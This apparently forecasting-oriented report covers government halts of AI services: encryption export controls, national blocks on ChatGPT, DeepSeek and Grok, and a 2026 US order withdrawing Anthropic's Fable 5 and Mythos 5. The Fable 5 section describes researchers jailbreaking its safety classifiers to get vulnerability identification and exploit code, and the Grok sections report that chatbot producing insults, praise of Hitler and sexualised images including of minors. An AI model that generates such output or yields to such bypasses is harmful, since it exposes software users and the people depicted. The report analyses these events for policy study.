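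Junger's case produced a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and in 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it would classify them. A federal court in Ohio rejected his challenge because it considered encryption code mainly functional. On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code.

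The Sixth Circuit left the controls in place and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the new export rules. It accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but required the government to show that the harms were real and that the rules would directly and materially reduce them. Junger settled, and explained in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that he had not wanted to risk the victory on appeal. Neither lawsuit produced a final judgment that the export controls were unconstitutional.

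### Why the controls gave way

The White House announced a new policy on 16 September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any key length to private customers abroad. They could go ahead if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of a complete request. Anyone publishing source code that was free to use had only to send the bureau a copy or its internet address. According to the US Information Agency's summary, USIA (2000), foreign employees in the United States would "no longer need an export license to work on encryption".

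Officials kept the controls that mattered most for intelligence. Exporters still needed a licence to sell foreign governments anything other than widely available retail products, and restrictions remained on seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.

The government retreated partly because strong encryption was already available abroad. PGP had been circulating for more than eight years. Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, argued in a 1997 brief that foreigners could easily obtain encryption software, and that the exemption for printed code undermined the government's argument. A foreign programmer could scan source code from a book and reproduce software that the rules restricted on disk.

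If foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere, the controls mainly cost American companies sales. In a memorandum, the White House (1996) acknowledged that the encryption market was important to the US economy. By January 2000 companies were warning that the European Union might let its own firms trade encryption freely, and the Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not be left at a disadvantage. That October the bureau removed the 30-day wait for exports to the EU and eight other countries. These records don't give a figure for the lost sales, but they show that officials were responding to concerns about American companies' ability to compete.

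The courts' influence is harder to judge. The government twice changed the rules shortly before a court was due to rule on them. Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department 24 days before Patel ruled against the State Department, and the 2000 relaxation came before the Ninth Circuit could rehear the appeal. But no court had forced officials to stop enforcing the controls. Soon after the May 1999 ruling, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) described the ruling's survival as "a huge 'if'". The 2000 policy also freed finished commercial products, going well beyond the source code at issue in Bernstein's victory. Litigation may explain the generous treatment of published code, but commercial pressure seems to explain the rest better.

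The government's original argument was stronger than this retreat might suggest. Export controls can be useful without stopping every copy of strong encryption. If most foreign buyers use whatever encryption comes with popular American products, keeping that encryption weak preserves some access, even though determined users can find PGP. The controls may have given intelligence agencies several valuable years of access. Outsiders cannot check this because the evidence was classified, and that secrecy also made it hard for officials to defend the policy once its costs to business were plain.

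### What a forecaster could have learned by 2025

The encryption controls are useful for estimating whether officials with a trigger and a motive would find a legal power to act. They do not belong in a base rate of forced halts, because Americans could use PGP at home throughout. By 2025 a forecaster could have known that the Commerce Department had controlled software before, had treated access by foreigners inside the United States as an export, and had written special rules when its ordinary exemptions would have limited its controls. That record would have justified assigning a fairly high probability to the legal power that the department used against Anthropic in 2026.

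The forecaster could also have expected such a power to work quickly against a single company, although the evidence from the 1990s is indirect. Commerce took 22 days to tell Junger that four of his five programs fell under its controls. No judge had to approve the decision, and an item that needs a licence stays off the foreign market until officials grant one. Bernstein won his appeal more than four years after he sued, and even then the rules stayed in force. A company with foreign customers and staff can hardly ignore the licensing office for that long, and it has reason to stay on good terms with the office. The Ninth Circuit quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors described themselves as "effectively at the mercy of" export regulators and reluctant to criticise them in public.

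A constitutional challenge would have been a weak reason to lower the forecast. The encryption cases were slow, and they protected code that people write and read. An AI model consists largely of *weights*, billions of numbers that nobody reads as text, and a customer who sends questions to a company's server never receives the weights. Judges might extend the protection to such a model, but neither appeal ruling did. The government had also shown that it could avoid a final defeat by changing the rules, so a halt was more likely to end through a negotiated revision than a court order.

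How well an export order works depends on who holds copies of the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off every user at once. If it has published the weights, an order could stop it from distributing more copies, but the government could not recall the existing ones, any more than it could recall copies of PGP in 1991. For an open-weight model, a forecaster should therefore have put a much lower probability on an order ending its use than on an order being issued.

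## National blocks on chatbots, from Italy in 2023 to Grok in 2026

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can cut off one country and keep serving the others. In March 2023 Italy became the first Western country to make OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT. Italy had no AI-specific law at the time, so its block, like the later ones on DeepSeek and Grok, relied on older laws about personal data and online content.

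### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

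The inquiry quickly went beyond the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. It also had no age checks, although its terms required users to be at least 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers. These problems existed before March, but the leak gave the Garante a reason to look at a product that had been on the market for four months.

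The order of 30 March used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 58(2)(f) allows a national authority to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued the order alone under an urgency rule, and the full board ratified it nine days later. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, ten days after the leak.

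Italy's 2023 order barred OpenAI only from processing the data of people in the country. But a chatbot can't answer someone without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked its Italian users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government (The Decoder, 2023).

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and they held a video call two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April before the service could return. The company had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, and show the explanation to Italian users when they signed up or came back. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on their consent or on "legitimate interest", which requires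 a company to weigh its own reasons against people's rights. It had to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to this use of their data and a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. Returning users had to pass an age gate.

The condition about false statements came closest to requiring a change to the model, and OpenAI's response to it was the weakest. The company told the Garante on 28 April that it was still researching how to correct errors and would take requests by email or through a form for now. Its age gate asked new users for their date of birth and existing users to confirm that they were old enough. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) reported that OpenAI had carried out most of the measures.

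Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. According to the Garante's statement, carried in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had given more information to people across Europe and, in some cases, outside it. One country's block can therefore change a product in countries where it remains available.

The two remaining conditions had later deadlines, and OpenAI was slower to satisfy the Garante once the service was running again. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and placed notices in two papers as its required public information campaign. The Garante objected that OpenAI had done this without its prior agreement. In September OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to check users' ages, including by estimating them from selfies. The Garante had reserved the right to intervene urgently again, but it pursued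 its remaining complaints through an ordinary penalty case.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. The decision covered the training data, the privacy notices, the missing age checks, OpenAI's failure to report the leak to the Garante, and the earlier disputed campaign. OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision.

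The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), decided which country's authority could act and left open whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers for its cross-border processing mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could pursue it. The Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, more than eight months before the fine. The Garante had sent Ireland its file on ongoing violations, but argued that it could still punish those that had ended. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because the Garante had not reached a final decision when Ireland took over.

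In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish data protection authority to take up the accusations. *Establish, Then Escape?* is more doubtful, because OpenAI's conduct at launch predates any connection with Ireland, so the ruling may leave no authority able to punish it. This objection seems hard to answer if the Irish authority's power comes from the company's presence in Ireland.

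The ruling came almost three years after the block had ended and did not address whether the block was lawful. It does make a repeat harder, because Italy would now normally have to go through Ireland's data protection authority to block ChatGPT over personal data. ADVANT Nctm points out that Article 66 of the GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures for up to three months, which is longer than the 29-day block of 2023. A company with no EU base has less protection, because every national authority can act against it directly.

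Other European authorities had the same power in 2023 and did not use it to block ChatGPT. Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, but according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), none had published a final decision about the launch period by March 2026. The Garante's own habits explain better than the law why Italy acted alone. Eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, it had blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, over risks to children. For this kind of event, a forecaster may learn more from which regulator is looking at a company than from the statute.

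Regulators could also get results without a block. Ireland's authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and the delay lasted almost a year. That August it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

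In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched its Western competitors at a much lower cost. On 28 January the Garante asked the firms behind it what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The firms had 20 days to respond but replied the next day. They wrote that they had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to, and were not subject to EU data protection law. They had also removed their app from Italian app stores.

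The Garante found that Italians could still use DeepSeek's website. On 30 January, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed a "definitive" limitation under Article 58(2)(f), the power the regulator had used against OpenAI. The reasons included an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China, and the companies' failure to appoint an EU representative or answer the Garante's questions properly. A press release, Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

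OpenAI had accepted the Garante's authority and was back within a month. DeepSeek denied that the Garante had authority over it, and Cross-Border Data Forum described the Italian ban as still in place in March 2026. But the ban did not fully cut off access. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported that the web version still worked, and so did the app for anyone who had already downloaded it. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, so Italians could run the model on their own machines without sending the company any data.

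South Korea's case looks similar but has a different legal form. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Korean app stores on 15 February 2025, though people who already had it could go on using it. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* (2025) records this as an order under the Personal Information Protection Act. But the commission said it had "recommended" a suspension and DeepSeek had "accepted", as quoted in Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025). The Korea Times (2025) also reported that the commission considered the suspension voluntary. On that account, the suspension was a request that DeepSeek could lawfully have refused.

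The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts to a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy and let users keep their data out of training. The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The commission still could not verify by then that the transferred prompts had been deleted.

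### Grok in Turkey and South-East Asia

Grok is built into the social network X, where its answers often appear as public posts. In July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, it began crudely insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. On 9 July a court in Ankara ordered a block on about 50 of Grok's posts, under an internet law that allows blocks to protect public order. People in Turkey could still use Grok.

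Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the resulting images showed minors. Indonesia used its rules on prohibited online content, and Malaysia acted through its communications regulator. These blocks went further than earlier ones because both governments could have local internet providers cut off access without xAI's cooperation.

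X restricted the editing of pictures of real people and gave the governments assurances. The Philippines moved to restore access to Grok on 21 January, less than a week after blocking it. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after 22 days, on the condition that it could block Grok again if the violations resumed.

There seems to have been no further national block on a leading chatbot by early December 2026, although a short one in a small country would be easy to miss. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) concerned a change in security policy for work computers in Sweden's Government Offices, rather than a national block. The public was unaffected. Some staff could still reach both chatbots through an internal platform, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах*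 (2026).

Europe gained another way to act over content in August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). The Act relies mainly on risk assessments and fines. As a last resort, authorities can ask a court to restrict access to a service for four weeks, with possible extensions. The violation must be persistent, cause serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, so insults or a poor privacy notice would not qualify.

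In all these cases, officials used ordinary laws on data or content and affected access only within their own countries. None of them had to show that a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Where the company made concessions, a blocked or suspended service came back within 72 days, and in the Philippines within about a week. Italy's ban on DeepSeek is the exception, and it suggests that a service's return depends more on the company's willingness to deal with the regulator than on the seriousness of the original violation.

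### Was Italy's order the first forced halt?

There is a good argument that the first forced halt happened in Italy in 2023, three years before the American order against Anthropic. The Garante's decision was legally binding on OpenAI. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5, but the paid version gave access to GPT-4, released 16 days before the decision. GPT-4 was probably the most capable model the public could use. A government order therefore ended access to a frontier model in Italy, and on this argument a halt doesn't have to be worldwide to count.

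The narrow wording of Italy's order is a poor objection, because the June 2026 order did not demand a general shutdown either. The effect of Italy's order was limited to Italy because OpenAI could estimate from internet connections which users were there.

A better objection is that Italy halted a service rather than a model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot also ran on GPT-4 and remained available to Italians during the block. The Garante would probably have accepted the same model with a better privacy notice and a stricter age gate, which is roughly what OpenAI gave it. OpenAI's customers in other countries saw no change.

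The case for calling Italy's block the first is also weaker if countries outside the West are counted. In February 2023, Chinese regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. But OpenAI had never officially served China, so it is debatable whether the instruction suspended anything.

On balance, Italy's order was a forced halt, and the first well-documented one of a frontier model in a single country. A worldwide withdrawal is a different kind of event, and putting both in one reference class would give a misleading forecast. At least one government blocked a leading chatbot nationally in 2023, 2025 and 2026, if DeepSeek's leaky ban counts. With three such years out of four, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%, for a national block in a further year. A worldwide withdrawal happened in only one of the four years, which gives 33%.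 Four years is far too short a record to trust either figure.

### Influence as a trigger

People who worry about AI's influence may be concerned that a chatbot produces illegal or offensive words or images, or that a model might shift the opinions of large numbers of people, for instance before an election. The Turkish court and the South-East Asian governments acted over illegal or offensive output. No government is known to have halted a frontier model because of evidence that it was changing people's minds.

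Italy's DeepSeek case came nearest to a block over political influence. ThePrint carried a report that Stanzione wanted reassurances about bias and electoral interference as well as about data, but the order that followed mentions neither bias nor electoral interference. An inadequate privacy policy is easy to prove because anyone can read it, while showing that a chatbot has swayed voters would take a careful experiment. Fear of influence may have been part of the Garante's motive, but the order doesn't show whether it was. In future, officials could easily halt a model because of its influence and record the halt as a privacy case, and a forecasting question that depends on the stated reason would then resolve the wrong way.

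Officials in the United States would find it much harder to act over speech. On 8 July 2025, the day before the Turkish order, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X. xAI removed posts itself, and no American authority ordered it to do anything. On 14 July the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

The First Amendment generally protects both insults to a president and praise of Hitler. If the government restricts speech because of its content, it usually has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Switching off a chatbot to prevent future answers would also resemble a prior restraint, the kind of rule that Daniel Bernstein challenged in the encryption cases. Officials would know before they sent the order that the company would have a strong case for an early injunction.

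It is less clear that a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule that the output of the chatbot company Character.AI was protected speech. If higher courts eventually decide that such output is not speech, much of the free-speech obstacle will disappear, though users could still argue that they have a right to receive the information.

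Some content, including sexual images of real children, has no First Amendment protection. In January 2026 California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing illegal sexual images, which is much the same harm that Indonesia and Malaysia acted on. But such a demand concerns only one function, and a judge would ask why the government had to close the whole chatbot when the company could disable image editing.

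The TikTok case suggests what American officials would do if they feared a model's influence. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, partly because China might manipulate what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on Congress's other justification, that China could collect Americans' data. Officials worried about a foreign chatbot would have good reason to base their case on data or foreign control too. With an American model, they can use federal purchasing. A presidential order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality, but left companies free to sell other models to everyone else.

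Forecasters should therefore treat influence and offensive content as fairly likely triggers for the next national block, particularly in countries that already block websites over insults or indecency. They should treat both as unlikely triggers for a worldwide withdrawal ordered from Washington, and if either did trigger one, the order would probably cite something other than speech.

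## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The only worldwide withdrawal so far arose from fear of cyberattacks and came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Much of the public account of those days comes from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the company, who contradict each other on several important points.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company kept its bans on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language.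 Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) pointed out that the government had never before put this label on an American business.

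The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled in August that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

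On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

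Both rulings came after the June order. In early June, a forecaster had only a preliminary injunction from March, which blocked parts of the designation while the case went on.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed its first Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave access to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic coordinated this programme, Project Glasswing, with US security agencies, and for a while its relations with the government seemed to be improving.

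Foreign governments and companies wanted access too. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials about roughly 50 more. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that the later group already had access when officials were told.

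One of the additions was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which officials suspected of having ties to China. In early June the White House asked Anthropic to cut the carrier off, and Anthropic did so immediately. Officials did not threaten export controls at that point, according to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom denies any link to China.

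The Washington Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo advised some caution about the report because Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 soon triggered the order, and the company's role would look smaller if controls were already on the way.

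### From the release to the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. It offered Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers.

Before the release, Anthropic had told government officials about it several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Agencies inside the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

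Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5, and its researchers found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's.

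In that version, which Herrera and Nolan heard from people familiar with Amazon, the warning was almost accidental. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quoted a person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, so the alarm probably didn't depend on one chance conversation.

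On Friday morning Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other senior officials. They then tried to reach Amodei. Officials said they were told he was at a wellness retreat, but Anthropic's spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon. According to that person, Anthropic offered other executives in the meantime, and Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes.

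At about 1 p.m., according to Anthropic's side, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat and gave no details. Amodei spoke to about half a dozen officials over three calls and argued that the bypass was narrow. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the officials had asked the NSA to review the problem, and that the agency had replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

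David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, wrote afterwards that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). These statements could both be more or less true. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that a repair would take weeks. Since nobody could have finished one that afternoon, Amodei could only withdraw Fable 5 or wait for an order, and he argued rather than withdraw it.

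Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter imposing the licence requirement reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. Anthropic maintained that the workaround exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos.

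Anthropic had already pointed to GPT-5.5. In later tests, it found that other weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic sent the research to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she read it. She explained in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the researchers had used code with known flaws, that Fable 5 refused at first, and that getting further took several manual steps. The result was the sort of work that defenders do every day to find flaws and check their repairs. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter arguing that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris's opinion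 carries more weight than most because she had read the research, but Anthropic chose her as a reader and she had no access to whatever the NSA knew.

The comparison with weaker models answers only part of the officials' concern. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 is roughly Mythos 5, which is more capable than GPT-5.5 without safeguards and which Anthropic itself would not release to the public. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* made the similar point that Fable 5 could pose risks large enough to prompt government intervention if its safeguards were easy to jailbreak. On this view, even a trivial bypass is worrying because it suggests that the safeguards are weak.

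Whether it was weak depends on how much further the same method could go. Anthropic said it had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A user could therefore get past them in one place and still be far from anything dangerous. The company contrasted this with a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding one. Nobody had found one by 30 June, although Anthropic expects somebody eventually will.

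According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI, which tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. That wording is Anthropic's paraphrase, published on the day the controls ended, when neither side had much reason to reopen the dispute. CAISI's reported assessment doesn't necessarily contradict the NSA, since safeguards can be very hard to remove but not impossible.

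The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of the dispute over what Amazon found. Officials may have known more than Amazon did, but if so, they have not published it.

### The terms of return

Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no company knows how to build. Two days later the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that would include a way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

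On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list had about 100 names, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. They ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

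The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close consultation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle a new one.

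Anthropic also made four commitments to the government. It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them. It will quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It will set up teams for joint security research and contribute computing power. It will also work with officials and competitors on a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

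These commitments expanded the company's work with government testers, which had already been going on for nearly two years. A common scale for jailbreaks was a newer idea, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Neither officials nor the company had such a scale on 12 June. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first measure.

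None of the published terms required Anthropic to check its users' nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what the company had changed to prevent foreigners' access. So although the order formally concerned foreign nationals, it ended with foreigners using Fable 5 on the same terms as Americans. This suggests that, at least for Fable 5, nationality was mainly the legal means of getting the model withdrawn.

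American organisations, by contrast, got Mythos 5 back first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over when its international partners could have it. The government does seem to have cared who the users were in this case.

### Why officials issued the order

The speed of the response and the rank of the people involved suggest that the alarm was real. Bessent had been worrying about Mythos and the banks for weeks, several companies had called, and the NSA had told the White House that the guardrails could be removed. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had obtained Mythos. Later reports about SK Telecom may explain that suspicion. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the White House never raised Chinese access when discussing the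 jailbreak and the controls with the company.

This account explains the order's scope better than the jailbreak alone does. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards to get around. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners would have wanted the order to cover both models. According to Nextgov, the order even cut off the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, and that suggests haste more than careful planning.

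The case that the order was retaliation begins with officials' public statements. Sacks had called Anthropic "woke" and accused it of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Two days after the order, Hegseth wrote that his department had thrown the company out "forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. Judge Lin's August ruling makes the suspicion more reasonable, because she found that the government had punished Anthropic before.

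But Lin was ruling on the Pentagon's decision, and the Pentagon didn't write the June letter. Sacks denied that the earlier dispute played any part. The administration had approved most of the new Glasswing partners and raised no objection to Fable 5's release. It asked for a voluntary withdrawal before it sent an order, and lifted the order 18 days later in return for fairly modest concessions. In the same month it asked OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms, to limit GPT-5.6. Officials looking for a chance to hurt Anthropic would probably have behaved differently. It is more plausible that, after months of fighting, officials gave Amodei less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a friendlier chief executive.

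Poor communication made a settlement less likely. Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline with no explanation, while officials believed the chief executive was hard to reach and wasn't taking them seriously. According to Fox Business, officials had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of Trump's new executive order on AI security, and so expected more deference. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order against the models if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

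The dispute was partly a misunderstanding, but by mid-afternoon Amodei knew that officials wanted Fable 5 taken down, and they knew why he objected. The two sides disagreed about the risk. A two-week deadline would have left time to build the classifier that eventually satisfied the government, and there might have been no order.

The most likely explanation is that officials demanded a withdrawal out of real alarm, heightened by the quarrel over Glasswing, and then ordered it when Amodei refused. The Pentagon dispute probably made them quicker to distrust him. Public reports contain no direct evidence that this dispute caused the order, but retaliation remains possible because the reports rely heavily on people defending one side.

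### Costs and reactions

Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, but the loudest complaints came from network defenders. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of frontier models, and that the halt was using up some of that time.

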